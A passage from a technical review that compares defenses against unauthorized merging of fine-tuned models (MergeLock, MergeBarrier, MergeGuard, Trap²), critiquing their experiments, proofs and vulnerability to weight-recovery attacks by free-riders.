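| Aerial scenes | 87.6% | 3.5% | 8.7% | 87.6% |
| Satellite images | 90.7% | 10.0% | 11.2% | 90.7% |
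| House numbers (SVHN) | 88.9% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 88.9% |
| Traffic signs | 88.4% | 4.5% | 10.4% | 88.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 90.8% | 7.1% | 22.5% | 90.8% |
| Textures | 78.3% | 4.5% | 7.2% | 78.1% |

Before realignment, MergeLock left the SUN397 merges at 3.8 percent accuracy, slightly lower than the 5.9 percent under PaRaMS. The difference has no practical importance, because both scores are close to guessing and either merged model would be useless to a free-rider.

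The appendix directly measures the loss along the straight line between two models' weights, which the PaRaMS experiments did not do. For four pairs of ordinary fine-tuned models, the loss stayed low along the whole line, but when one model in each pair was locked, it was high along almost all of it. This is good evidence that MergeLock moves a model out of the shared loss basin. Changing the merging coefficient didn't help the free-rider either. Merges with the locked SUN397 model had an accuracy of about 2 to 5 percent at every coefficient tested.

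Other merging methods also failed. Locking a model lowered average accuracy by 76 to 87 points with TIES and by about 73 to 83 points with AdaMerging. On the larger ViT-L/14, locking lowered it by 84 to 91 points with task arithmetic.

To test language models, the group fine-tuned Flan-T5-base, a model that writes its answers as text, on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They locked only the self-attention layers and left the cross-attention layers, which connect the model's two halves, unchanged. Ordinary merges averaged between 79.0 and 88.3 percent, while almost every merge with a locked model scored exactly zero. Scores can fall below chance here because a broken text generator may not produce any valid answer.

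Guo and colleagues later confirmed the basic effect in merges of several models at once. Average accuracy on the locked model's task fell from 67.23 to 5.10 percent on ViT-B/32 and from 84.58 to 4.27 percent on ViT-L/14. The smaller drop with GPT-2, from 68.79 to 54.80 percent, understates the defense because six of the seven language tasks in that test have just two possible answers, so guessing gets about half the answers right. Sentiment classification, at 67.75 percent, was one task where some skill may have survived.

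The same group also tested Qwen2-7B, a language model with rotary embeddings, on following instructions, mathematics and programming. The average score fell from 49.10 to 2.26. This result supports MergeLock only if the locked model still worked by itself, which would require using the restricted matrices for its queries and keys.

### What the realignment test leaves open

MergeLock's main claimed advantage is that it resists the kind of realignment that defeated PaRaMS, and the table seems to support this. Realignment raised the accuracy of merges with the locked SUN397 model only from 3.8 to 5.4 percent.

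Some pairs recovered more than average. After realignment, merging the locked house-number model with the handwritten-digit model gave an average accuracy of 60.8 percent across the two tasks, up from 12.9. That average doesn't show how much of the protected skill came back. But even if the merged model read every handwritten digit correctly, it must have read at least 21.6 percent of the house numbers correctly, about twice the rate of guessing. On ViT-L/14 this partial recovery mostly disappeared.

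The more serious problem is the attack itself. Wang and colleagues used a method that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, had developed to help merge ordinary models. For each head, it looks for one rotation R that brings the locked query and key weights as close as possible to those of another model:

minimize ‖W_Q′R − W_Q″‖² + ‖W_K′R − W_K″‖²

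Here W_Q′ and W_K′ are the locked weights, W_Q″ and W_K″ are the other model's, and the biases are left out for simplicity. The best R has an exact formula, so finding it takes only a few seconds. A second rotation does the same for the values and outputs.

No rotation can undo a general invertible matrix A. To unlock a head, the free-rider has to multiply the queries by A⁻¹ and the keys by Aᵀ. A single matrix can do both only if A⁻¹ = Aᵀ, which is true only when A is itself a rotation or a reflection. A general matrix also stretches space by different amounts in different directions. It turns a circle into an ellipse, and rotating the ellipse can't turn it back into a circle.

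The measured distances fit this explanation. MergeLock moved the SUN397 model's query and key weights to an average distance of 270.3 from the base model's, compared with 20.1 for PaRaMS, and realignment reduced the distance only to 237.5. Distance is weak evidence of how hard a change is to reverse, though Wang and colleagues treat the remaining distance as a sign of robustness. For example, a developer could move the weights very far by multiplying all the queries by 1,000 and dividing all the keys by 1,000, and anyone could reverse the change by finding that one number.

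The comparison with PaRaMS is therefore uneven. PaRaMS was tested against an attack designed to reverse its shuffling and scaling, while MergeLock was tested against one that could not have reversed it even in principle. The rotation search would have failed against the scaling in PaRaMS too. The search isn't especially powerful in its intended use either. When Zhang and colleagues averaged two separately trained image models, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 7.60 to 10.22 percent, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes. It helped more with some language models. Their method also has an optional step that rescales the queries by one number and the keys by its inverse, but one number can't correct dozens of different stretches.

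The test also matched the locked model to another fine-tuned model instead of the public base model. This probably matters less, because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that either model would work as the reference.

Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who searches over all invertible matrices, and that search is not difficult. A head in ViT-B/32 has 64 coordinates, so A contains 4,096 unknown numbers. The query weights alone provide 49,152 approximate equations, since each locked weight should nearly equal a combination of known base weights. Guo and colleagues later solved these equations by least squares and recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Wang and colleagues' test therefore doesn't show that recovery is infeasible without data or heavy computation, as they claim.

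A free-rider might also be able to bypass the lock, because MergeLock leaves the feed-forward layers unchanged. They could replace the locked attention weights with the base model's and merge only what fine-tuning changed in the feed-forward layers. Wang and colleagues don't test this, and how much of the skill would survive probably depends on the task. MergeLock also fails on adapters released without the full model. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* tries to address this with a training-time defense.

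### A key for authorized merging

Wang and colleagues suggest that the secret matrices could serve as a key. A developer would publish the locked model for everyone and give the matrices to chosen partners, who would multiply each set of locked weights by the appropriate inverse to recover the original fine-tuned model and then merge it normally. Wang and colleagues mention the idea in one sentence of their introduction and report no experiment on it, but the algebra is straightforward.

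The key for ViT-B/32 would contain about 1.2 million numbers, roughly one percent of the model, in 288 secret matrices, two for each of the 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. If a random number generator produced the matrices, the developer could send just the generator's starting value and the code. PaRaMS could work the same way if the developer kept a record of the shuffles and scaling factors.

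The developer has little control over a key of this kind after sharing it. The key unlocks the whole model for every kind of merge, and a partner can pass on either the key or the unlocked weights. The developer could lock each partner's copy differently, but every copy would unlock to the same weights, so leaked unlocked weights wouldn't reveal which partner had leaked them. Privately sending partners the original model would achieve much the same thing but require a larger download.

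MergeLock's key is less secret than a cryptographic key, because a free-rider can work it out from the public base model, whose weights are close to the ones MergeLock disguises. By contrast, a well-encrypted file reveals almost nothing about its contents to someone without the key.

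## Rotating attention weights and rewriting feed-forward layers as polynomials (MergeBarrier, November 2025)

In *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to protect the feed-forward layers that MergeLock leaves unchanged. After a model is trained, their defense, MergeBarrier, multiplies the attention weights by a secret matrix and replaces the feed-forward layers with polynomials that give nearly the same outputs. The final version appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, an AI conference.

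### One matrix for queries and keys

For each attention head, the developer picks an orthogonal matrix P, meaning a rotation or reflection. Its transpose is also its inverse, so the same P works for the queries Q and the keys K:

(QP)(KP)ᵀ = QPPᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ

Orthogonal matrices never magnify rounding errors, whereas some of MergeLock's random matrices could. But they are a much smaller family. Li and colleagues' proof also covers only the queries and keys, with no matching change to the values and outputs.

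Like PaRaMS, MergeBarrier looks for the change that should do the most damage. Suppose a free-rider averages the protected model with another one. The merged attention scores depend on the product of the averaged query and key weights, which expands into four terms. P cancels in the two terms that involve a single model, so the damage comes from the two that multiply one model's queries by the other's keys. The developer doesn't know the other model, so Li and colleagues settle for moving their own weights as far as possible:

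maximize ‖W_qP − W_q‖² = 2‖W_q‖² − 2 trace(PW_qᵀW_q)

Here W_q holds the head's query weights. The best P reverses every eigenvector of W_qᵀW_q that has a positive eigenvalue. W_qᵀW_q has no negative eigenvalues, and for a trained head it almost certainly has no zero ones either. P therefore reverses every direction, so it simply multiplies all the query and key weights by −1, though Li and colleagues don't mention this. This makes geometric sense, because the farthest a vector can get from its starting point without changing length is the exact opposite direction.

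Flipping the signs of one model's query and key weights would ruin a plain average. The two models' weights are almost equal, so after the flip they would nearly cancel. The merged attention scores would be close to zero, and the head would attend to every available position about equally. But the flip would be easy to notice and reverse, since nearly every query and key weight would be the negative of its counterpart in the base model. PaRaMS already includes this case, with every scaling factor set to −1.

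Li and colleagues may have used a less obvious matrix in practice. To save time, they use an approximation that computes only the leading eigenvectors, and their formula does not constrain P in the remaining directions.

### What rotary position embeddings allow

Li and colleagues' proof leaves out the rotary position embeddings in LLaMA-2, the model family they tested. LLaMA-2 rotates its queries and keys after computing them from the weights but before comparing them. If R is the net rotation for two words a certain distance apart, multiplying the queries and keys by P changes the score from QRKᵀ to QPRPᵀKᵀ. R now separates P from Pᵀ, so they cancel only if PR = RP. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* shows that this has to hold at every distance. At distance zero R does nothing, so any P preserves a word's score with itself, but generally not its scores with other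 words.

For example, take the query (1, 0) and the key (0, 1), and let P swap the two coordinates. Their dot product is zero before and after the swap. Suppose the words are far enough apart that R turns the key by 90 degrees, from (0, 1) to (−1, 0), which gives a score of −1. After the swap, the query is (0, 1) and the key is (1, 0), which R turns to (0, 1), so the score becomes +1.

The orthogonal matrices that do work rotate each pair of coordinates by its own angle. A LLaMA-2-13B head has 128 coordinates, so the developer can choose 64 angles, compared with 8,128 for an unrestricted rotation. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses such symmetries to compress models, derives the same restriction and doesn't use the query-key rotations because they have "too few parameters" for its purpose. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* proves that, for almost all weights, the only other changes to the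 queries and keys that preserve the outputs are rescaling each pair and reordering whole heads.

A general orthogonal matrix would therefore change how LLaMA-2 behaves, probably badly, yet Li and colleagues report almost no loss of standalone accuracy. The sign flip could explain this, because multiplying by −1 is the same as rotating every pair by 180 degrees, which is allowed. Their results don't show which matrices they used, but on a model with rotary embeddings, the attention half of MergeBarrier must be either much simpler than the paper suggests or inexact.

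### Turning neurons into polynomials

In the feed-forward layers, MergeBarrier replaces the nonlinear function σ with a polynomial. The idea comes from TaylorMLP, which Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, designed to let people try a model without seeing all its original weights. Near a chosen point c, a Taylor expansion gives

σ(z) ≈ a₀ + a₁(z − c) + a₂(z − c)² + … + a_N(z − c)^N

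where aₙ is the nth derivative of σ at c divided by n factorial. The developer multiplies these numbers into the layer's second matrix, W₂, and publishes one matrix of products for each power instead of W₂ itself.

LLaMA-2 uses the activation function SiLU, which is close to z/2 + z²/4 when z is near zero. At z = 1, SiLU equals 0.731 and the polynomial gives 0.75, so the error is small. If a neuron has an output weight of 3, the developer multiplies the polynomial by 3 and publishes the coefficients 1.5 and 0.75, so the weight 3 no longer appears anywhere.

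Errors can become very large farther from c. With SiLU and c = 0, adding terms makes the expansion converge only for inputs between about −3.14 and 3.14, although Wang, Chuang and colleagues claim that it does so for every input. At z = 4, SiLU equals 3.93, but the second-order polynomial gives 6 and the eighth-order one gives −4.6. TaylorMLP reduces these errors by centering each neuron's expansion on the midpoint of the values it takes on a large collection of text. This seems to be enough in practice. Llama-3-8B averaged 0.440 on four question-answering benchmarks, and its TaylorMLP version averaged 0.434 with second-order polynomials and 0.440 with fourth-order ones.

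The released model no longer has the architecture of its base model, so it needs its own code to run and has no W₂ for standard merging tools to combine. It also needs more computation. With TaylorMLP, Llama-3-8B took 2.19 times as long to generate each token at second order, 4.32 times at fourth order and 10.45 times at eighth order. Wang, Chuang and colleagues wanted this delay so that people could test a model but would need permission to use it on a large scale.

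Li and colleagues say that MergeBarrier has minimal effect on speed because a computer can evaluate all the powers in parallel, but they give no timings. Parallel computation might shorten the wait, but it doesn't reduce the total work or memory required. In LLaMA-2-13B, the W₂ matrices contain about 2.8 billion weights, so rewriting all of them adds that many numbers for every extra power. The speed of text generation usually depends on how fast the processor can read weights from memory, so a minimal slowdown is hard to believe without measurements.

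### Can a free-rider recover the weights?

Li and colleagues argue that nobody can work backwards from the polynomial coefficients to W₂, because there are far more unknowns than equations. They write the relationship as

diag(ξ)W = Ŵ

where W holds the original weights, Ŵ the published ones, and diag(ξ) is a diagonal matrix of Taylor coefficients. But this formula only multiplies each neuron's output weights by a single number. In one LLaMA-2-13B layer, Ŵ supplies 70,778,880 equations, and the unknowns outnumber them by just 13,824, one for each neuron. The free-rider can estimate the missing numbers by comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the base model, as in the realignment attack on PaRaMS.

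They may not even need the base model. In TaylorMLP, the developer has to publish c because the model can't run without it, and LLaMA-2 has no bias terms to hide the point at which the derivatives were taken, so anyone can calculate the coefficients and divide them out. In the example above, the first derivative of SiLU at zero is 0.5, so dividing 1.5 by 0.5 recovers the original weight of 3.

Li and colleagues make a stronger claim about a free-rider who does use the base model. They say that recovery reduces to Learning With Errors (LWE), a problem that underlies much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. They also say that LWE is "widely regarded as NP-hard," which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

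As *NoMod* (2025) explains, LWE asks for a secret list of whole numbers s, given a known matrix A and the result

b = As + e (mod q)

where e is a list of small random errors and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by q. With q = 17 and the secret (3, 5), one equation might use the known numbers 5 and 11. The exact total is 5 × 3 + 11 × 5 = 70, which leaves a remainder of 2, and an error of 1 turns this into 3. Without errors, ordinary linear algebra finds the secret quickly. With them, the best known methods become impractical as the secret gets longer.

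Cryptographers' good reasons for thinking LWE is hard don't include NP-hardness. When Oded Regev introduced the problem in 2005, he proved that any efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. *Ring Learning With Errors* (2019) points out that this reduction can't be used to prove NP-hardness. The approximations are so loose that such a proof would disprove the standard conjecture in complexity theory that NP and coNP are different.

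Plain LWE still looks secure. In November 2026, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that is much faster in theory on some structured versions of LWE. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by the cryptography review group CIRG, says that Anthropic found no better attack on the unstructured lattices behind plain LWE.

But the hardness of LWE doesn't protect MergeBarrier, because the reduction runs in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues rewrite weight recovery to look like LWE, which doesn't show that recovery is hard, since many easy problems can be written as special cases of hard ones. A proof of hardness would have to show that anyone who could recover the weights could also solve LWE.

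Li and colleagues' equation also fails to match LWE because its error has a different source. In LWE, someone deliberately adds random errors, while the error in this equation is whatever remains after the attacker's own guesses about the weights and coefficients. Li and colleagues also attribute uncertainty to the Taylor remainder, the part of σ that the polynomial misses. The remainder affects the model's outputs, but it adds no noise to the published coefficients because the developer calculates them from exact derivatives.

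Li and colleagues also drop the modulus, reasoning that q is large enough to ignore. This removes much of the difficulty of LWE, although they say the result is still standard LWE. *Security Analysis of Integer Learning with Errors with Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes how ordinary least squares solves the version without a modulus, given enough equations and well-behaved errors. The attacker calculates (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀb and rounds each entry to the nearest whole number. A free-rider doesn't need to recover the weights exactly, because slightly inaccurate weights would still merge.

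### Tests on LLaMA-2-13B

The experiments used three models fine-tuned from LLaMA-2-13B: WizardLM for following instructions, WizardMath for mathematics, and a version trained on Code Alpaca for programming. Li and colleagues protected one model at a time, merged it with one or both of the others, and tested the merged model on the protected model's specialty. For mathematics they used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

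They assumed that the free-rider would put the base model's weights back into the rewritten feed-forward layers before merging. This avoids having to recover anything, but it discards whatever the protected model had learned in those layers. The table gives GSM8K accuracy when the free-rider merged WizardMath, the protected model, with WizardLM. The last row, calculated from the published results, averages all 36 scores across the three specialties.

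| Merging method | No defense | Full MergeBarrier | Attention only | Feed-forward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 62.17% | 0.00% | 21.20% | 56.12% |
| TIES | 24.93% | 3.75% | 18.93% | 22.62% |
| DARE, task arithmetic | 60.17% | 4.01% | 11.51% | 59.87% |
| DARE, TIES | 30.39% | 10.98% | 23.24% | 27.44% |
| Average of all tests | 40.3% | 4.9% | 18.5% | 35.1% |

Standalone accuracy barely changed. WizardMath fell from 58.76 to 57.88 percent on GSM8K, a difference of about a dozen problems out of 1,319. WizardLM's instruction-following score fell from 45.59 to 45.53, and the programming model's score stayed at 27.80.

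In Li and colleagues' ablation, average merged accuracy was 3.79 times the full method's with attention protection alone, and 7.19 times with feed-forward protection alone. Used alone, the polynomials lowered the free-rider's merged accuracy by only about five percentage points on average, because a merge can do without most of what fine-tuning changed in the feed-forward layers. They matter more once the attention weights are disguised too, since the free-rider can then no longer rely on the feed-forward layers to carry the skill. Attention protection still accounts for most of the method's effect, and it is the part that rotary embeddings restrict.

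The comparison with PaRaMS is less informative. Merges with PaRaMS averaged 8.15 times the accuracy of merges with MergeBarrier, almost as high as with no defense, but only because Li and colleagues had first used the base model to undo PaRaMS. They didn't try to undo MergeBarrier's attention matrix in the same way. Wang and colleagues' rotation search failed against MergeLock, but it would suit MergeBarrier well because a single rotation or reflection restores both the queries and the keys.

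In later tests by Guo and colleagues, MergeBarrier was weaker even before anyone tried to undo it. It reduced merged GSM8K accuracy on Qwen2-7B from 66.79 to 19.71 percent, while PaRaMS and MergeLock both reduced it to about 2 percent. Merged ViT-B/32 models averaged 29.32 percent accuracy with MergeBarrier and between 5 and 6 percent with each of the other two. MergeBarrier did much better on the larger ViT-L/14, where it reduced merged accuracy to 7.00 percent. ViT-B/32 doesn't use rotary embeddings, so they can't explain the weak result there. A more likely reason is that MergeBarrier leaves the values and outputs of each attention head unchanged, so the free-rider can still merge those normally.

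## Spreading and partly subtracting what fine-tuning learned (MergeGuard, November 2025)

PaRaMS, MergeLock and the attention half of MergeBarrier all disguise a model's weights with changes that cancel inside the network, so in principle the outputs stay the same. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, by Chen, Tsai and colleagues, introduces MergeGuard, a defense without that guarantee. MergeGuard alters what the model has learned, so the researchers rely on tests to confirm that the model still performs well by itself. They posted the paper in November 2025 and presented it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026.

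MergeGuard penalizes large weights during fine-tuning, then subtracts part of the task vector from the finished model. These changes don't have to cancel out, so rotary position embeddings and gated feed-forward layers pose no special problem. However, the developer needs training data and has to accept some loss of standalone accuracy. The method applies only to full fine-tuned models, not to adapters.

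### Spreading the task over many weights

During fine-tuning, the developer minimizes

task loss + α × (sum of all squared weights)

with α = 0.01. This L2 penalty is a standard tool in machine learning, and it favors many small weights over a few large ones. Suppose two inputs always have the same value and a neuron has to output twice that value. The weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) both work, but their squares add up to 4 and 2, so the penalty favors (1, 1).

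Chen and colleagues reason that methods such as TIES succeed because they keep only a few changes from each model, so these seldom conflict. A skill that depends on many small changes should be easier for merging to dilute or disturb. It should also survive the loss of some of those changes, as the next step requires.

The penalty applies to the complete weights, not just to the changes from fine-tuning. It may therefore pull a pretrained weight of 0.50 down to 0.45 even if that weight has little to do with the new task. The task vector then contains a change of −0.05 that is unrelated to the new skill.

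### Choosing which weights to subtract

The developer next disables each layer in turn and measures how much accuracy the model loses. The tenth of the layers that matter most stay as they are. In the other layers, the developer selects the most significant tenth of the weights, though the paper doesn't define significance. If the layers are all the same size, this comes to 9 percent of the model. The protected weights are then

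protected weights = fine-tuned weights − β × mask × task vector

where the mask is 1 for each selected weight and 0 for every other. In a selected position, the protected model keeps (1 − β) of the change that fine-tuning made. Chen and colleagues describe β as a small factor but set it to 1 in all their experiments, which returns every selected weight to its value in the base model. In language models they leave out the word embeddings, the final normalization and the output layer, because changing those could make the model collapse.

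Finding the important layers is slow. On ViT-L/14, it took from 52 minutes for the texture model to more than nine hours for the scene model. On language models, it took about five to eleven hours. PaRaMS took under a minute on the smaller ViT-B/32.

### What happens to protected models

Standalone accuracy fell in every image test. The abstract reports a loss of less than 1.5 percent, but the average over the eight ViT-L/14 models fell by 1.8 points, from 94.1 to 92.4 percent. The satellite model lost 4.4 points and the car model lost 4.1. The ablation lists lower standalone scores for three of the same protected models. With those scores, the average loss would be about 3 points.

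Merging did far more damage. In the paper's leading example, the merged model's accuracy on traffic signs (GTSRB) fell from 86.78 to 12.19 percent, or to 12.91 percent in the detailed results. The merged Gemma 2, a nine-billion-weight language model from Google, fell from 69.6 to 1.52 percent on the GSM8K mathematics problems. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it fell from 64.02 to 21.34 percent, so it still solved 35.

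The table gives merged accuracy under task arithmetic on ViT-L/14, with each step alone and with both together. It also shows how well the base model does each task without fine-tuning.

| Protected task | Base model, unmerged | Merge, no defense | Merge, penalty only | Merge, subtraction only | Merge, full MergeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 68.2% | 73.9% | 76.4% | 75.9% | 54.3% |
| Cars | 77.9% | 82.1% | 72.3% | 77.3% | 38.2% |
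| Aerial scenes | 71.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 75.3% | 56.5% |
| Satellite images | 62.7% | 94.1% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 54.9% |
| House numbers | 58.5% | 87.9% | 81.2% | 77.9% | 47.3% |
| Traffic signs | 50.6% | 86.7% | 12.2% | 64.9% | 12.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 76.4% | 98.9% | 13.4% | 83.6% | 11.4% |
| Textures | 55.4% | 65.6% | 63.6% | 54.2% | 46.7% |
| Average | 65.1% | 84.5% | 59.9% | 73.6% | 40.3% |

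The results for traffic signs and handwritten digits, which the paper emphasizes, come almost entirely from the penalty. On the other six tasks, the two steps reinforce each other. The penalty alone lowers average merged accuracy there by 6 points and the subtraction alone by 8, but together they lower it by 32.

The defense worked even on scenes, where the merged model scored 54 percent, because the free-rider could have scored 68 percent with the public base model. The merged model did worse than the base model on all eight tasks, so the free-rider gained nothing from the protected model.

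Merged accuracy depends heavily on the merging method. On traffic signs, it was 2.19 percent with AdaMerging and 44.28 percent with a plain average. On handwritten digits, it was 11.35 percent with task arithmetic and 71.37 percent with AdaMerging. But even a free-rider who picked the best of the four methods for each task would average only 60.8 percent, still below the base model's accuracy.

Some of the results are hard to explain. When Chen and colleagues averaged the protected car model with one other model, accuracy on cars was about 0.5 percent, but in their main test of plain averaging it was 76.63 percent. Textures showed the opposite pattern, with accuracy of about 54 percent in pairs and 2.61 percent in the main test. In those pairs, the merged model also kept the free-rider's own skill, with accuracy of 79 percent or more on every task. MergeGuard therefore doesn't reliably ruin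 the free-rider's model, though Chen and colleagues say this was never their aim.

The paper also tested MergeGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5, protecting a version fine-tuned on the anime series *Naruto* and merging it with one fine-tuned on paintings. The merged model could no longer draw the *Naruto* character, although its pictures didn't turn into noise as they did with PaRaMS. However, the free-rider's painting model could already draw the character before the merge. The experiment therefore shows that merging destroyed an ability the painting model already had, which is weaker evidence that MergeGuard stops a new ability from spreading.

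### Does the subtraction rotate the task vector?

Chen and colleagues explain the collapse geometrically. They argue that the subtraction rotates the protected model's task vector away from the free-rider's, and that the merged model's extra loss is approximately

λ₁λ₂ × ‖τ_def‖ × ‖τ_fr‖ × (1 − cos φ)

Here τ_def and τ_fr are the developer's and the free-rider's task vectors, λ₁ and λ₂ are their merging coefficients, and φ is the angle between the two vectors. According to the paper, an angle above 30 degrees is enough to push the merged model out of the shared loss basin.

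Shrinking some coordinates of a vector usually changes its direction. If the task vector is (3, 4) and the mask selects the second coordinate, β = ½ gives (3, 2) and β = 1 gives (3, 0), which is 53 degrees from the original direction. In a real model, the angle depends on how much of the task vector's squared length lies in the selected weights. With β = 1, a 30-degree turn requires the selected weights to hold a quarter of the squared length. If the developer selects the largest changes and their sizes follow a bell curve, the selected weights would hold about 40 percent, which would turn the vector by nearly 39 degrees.

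But that is the angle between the task vector and its own earlier direction. The paper defines φ as the angle to the free-rider's task vector and calculates it before the subtraction, so neither β nor the mask affects it. There is also little reason to expect that removing coordinates would create a conflict with the free-rider's changes. If fine-tuning raised a weight by 0.02, subtraction with β = 1 cancels the increase, and only a β above 1 would turn it into a decrease.

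The formula also conflicts with results from ordinary merging. The task vectors in Ilharco and colleagues' experiments merge well even though they are nearly perpendicular, which is three times the angle that supposedly ruins a merge. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) also reports good results from adding the task vectors of unrelated tasks.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, derive nearly the opposite relationship. In their approximation, which treats a model's output as a linear function of small weight changes, interference is proportional to the absolute value of cos φ, so it is smallest at 90 degrees. To test this, they added a term to fine-tuning that pushes task vectors toward right angles, and the accuracy of an eight-model merge on ViT-L/14 rose from 84.07 to 88.23 percent.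 Moving two task vectors from 30 degrees apart to 90 should therefore help a merge.

A more likely cause is the penalty's effect on the pretrained weights. If MergeGuard only weakened the new skill, merged accuracy would fall toward the base model's 65.1 percent, but it falls to 40.3. The protected task vector therefore seems to contain something that lowers accuracy when a free-rider adds only a fraction of it. Changes to the pretrained weights could have this effect, because the network may need all of those changes together to work. Chen and colleagues' theory treats the penalty's effect as random noise that averages to zero, but the penalty always pulls weights toward zero. This explanation is also untested, and it doesn't explain why the subtraction adds so much on six of the tasks. Measuring the loss along the line between the base and protected models, as Wang and colleagues did for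 MergeLock, would help settle the question.

### Could a free-rider undo it?

With β = ½, a free-rider who knew which weights were selected could reverse the subtraction by doubling the remaining changes to them. With β = 1, the selected weights are easy to find because they exactly match the base model's, but the changes fine-tuning made to them are gone, so rescaling can't restore them.

The free-rider may not need those changes. The protected model reads 98.25 percent of traffic signs correctly without them, so the remaining weights still contain the skill. The free-rider could add the whole protected task vector to the base model, restoring the working protected model, and then add a small share of their own task vector. PaRaMS would block this because the free-rider's changes would reach the wrong neurons, but MergeGuard doesn't deliberately reorder anything. The experiments used the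 standard coefficients for each merging method, so it is unknown how large that share could become before the protected skill failed.

Chen and colleagues tested two other attacks. The first, Unmask, merges the models as usual and then subtracts 0.3 times the protected model's weights. It raised average merged accuracy from 40.26 to 64.64 percent. They conclude that the subtraction removes useful information along with the disturbance, but simple algebra shows that it removes everything. If the merging coefficient is also 0.3, as the paper's notation implies, the result is

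base + 0.3 × (protected − base) + 0.3 × (other task vectors) − 0.3 × protected = 0.7 × base + 0.3 × (other task vectors)

The protected weights cancel out completely, so Unmask leaves the protected model out of the merge and couldn't have recovered the protected skill. This explains why the accuracy is so close to the base model's 65.12 percent.

The other attack, Graderase, retrains the merged model. The free-rider uses a little training data to estimate v, the direction in which MergeGuard disturbed the weights, and then removes the part of each training update g that lies along v:

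g′ = g − (g · v / ‖v‖²) v

Average accuracy rose to 51.77 percent, but accuracy on traffic signs and handwritten digits stayed at 14.58 and 10.28 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor recovery to errors in estimating v. But even a perfect estimate would hinder recovery, because the formula blocks movement along v in both directions, which keeps training from reversing the disturbance as well as from worsening it. Ordinary retraining would have been a more natural test, although it would exceed the computing budget that the paper allows a free-rider.

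### The June 2026 retest

Guo and colleagues tested MergeGuard independently and found that it reduced standalone accuracy more than its designers had reported. On ViT-L/14 the average fell from 94.31 to 90.19 percent, more than twice the loss in the original paper's main results. On ViT-B/32 it fell from 88.81 to 86.31 percent, mostly because the scene model dropped from 74.54 to 63.82 percent. GPT-2 lost about four points. Guo and colleagues attribute the losses to the penalty, which they say constrains the whole network.

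Merged accuracy on ViT-L/14 was 43.41 percent, close to the original result. On ViT-B/32 it was 33.97 percent, compared with 67.23 percent for undefended merges. PaRaMS and MergeLock brought the same merges close to guessing, so MergeGuard does much less to make a merged model unusable. It still keeps the merged model from gaining the fine-tuned skill, since 33.97 percent is below the 48.3 percent average that Ilharco and colleagues measured for the ViT-B/32 base model on these eight tasks. The drop was smaller with GPT-2, where merged accuracy fell from 68.79 to 58.20 percent.

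These results reverse the original paper's comparison, in which accuracy fell by an average of 52.11 points with MergeGuard and 30.76 with PaRaMS. Chen and colleagues measured each fall from the model's standalone accuracy, so the figures include the loss that any merge would cause. Compared with undefended merges, the falls were about 44 and 21 points. Chen and colleagues' merges with PaRaMS averaged 63.4 percent accuracy on ViT-L/14, while Guo and colleagues' averaged 6.05 percent on the same model and tasks. Earlier tests by other groups agree with the lower figure, so the original comparison probably used a weak version of PaRaMS.

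PaRaMS loses most of its advantage once a free-rider realigns the weights with the base model. MergeGuard is harder to reverse this way because it discards information instead of disguising it. Guo and colleagues' own attack raised MergeGuard's merged accuracy on ViT-B/32 only to 50.56 percent.

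## Training an update to fail when it is rescaled (Trap², January 2026)

MergeGuard works only on complete fine-tuned models, but many developers release just an adapter. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes Trap², which works for both kinds of release. Merging usually changes the strength of an update, so the developer trains the update during fine-tuning to work at full strength and fail at any other. The group posted the paper in January 2026 and published it at ICML, a machine learning conference, later that year.

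### Why the earlier defenses don't suit adapters

The user of an adapter runs the model with the weights W₀ + ΔW, where W₀ is the public base model and ΔW is the adapter's update. The developer controls only ΔW. The secret matrices in PaRaMS and MergeLock cancel only when they act on the complete weights. If the developer applies a matrix A and its inverse to the update alone, the product of the query and key weights becomes

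(Q₀ + ΔQ·A)(K₀ + ΔK·(A⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = Q₀K₀ᵀ + Q₀A⁻¹ΔKᵀ + ΔQ·A·K₀ᵀ + ΔQ·ΔKᵀ

Q₀ and K₀ are the base model's query and key weights, and ΔQ and ΔK are the adapter's changes to them. A cancels in the last term but remains in the two middle ones, which multiply an adapter change by a base weight. Suppose a query weight and a key weight are both 1 and the adapter adds 0.1 to each, so their product is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. Multiplying one change by 10 and dividing the other by 10 makes the product 2 × 1.01 = 2.02, so the model no longer behaves as it did.

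The developer could instead disguise the complete weights and publish their difference from the base model. That difference is

(W₀ + ΔW)A − W₀ = W₀(A − I) + ΔW·A

where I is the identity matrix. The term W₀(A − I) generally changes the weight matrix in every direction, while an adapter of rank 16 can change it in only 16. In ViT-B/32, where these matrices have 768 dimensions, squeezing the difference into an adapter discards most of the disguise and leaves a model that computes something else.

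Jang and colleagues tried both approaches with ViT-B/32 on eight image datasets, the seven from the original PaRaMS tests and one of aircraft types. Unprotected adapters averaged 88.1 percent accuracy on their own. MergeLock reduced this to 6.3 percent when applied to the update alone and 4.2 percent when compressed into an adapter, so the adapters were unusable even before merging. PaRaMS kept standalone accuracy at 87.6 and 84.4 percent, respectively, but barely hindered merging. Merging all eight adapters by task arithmetic gave an average accuracy of 48.29 percent with PaRaMS on the update and 48.27 percent without any defense.

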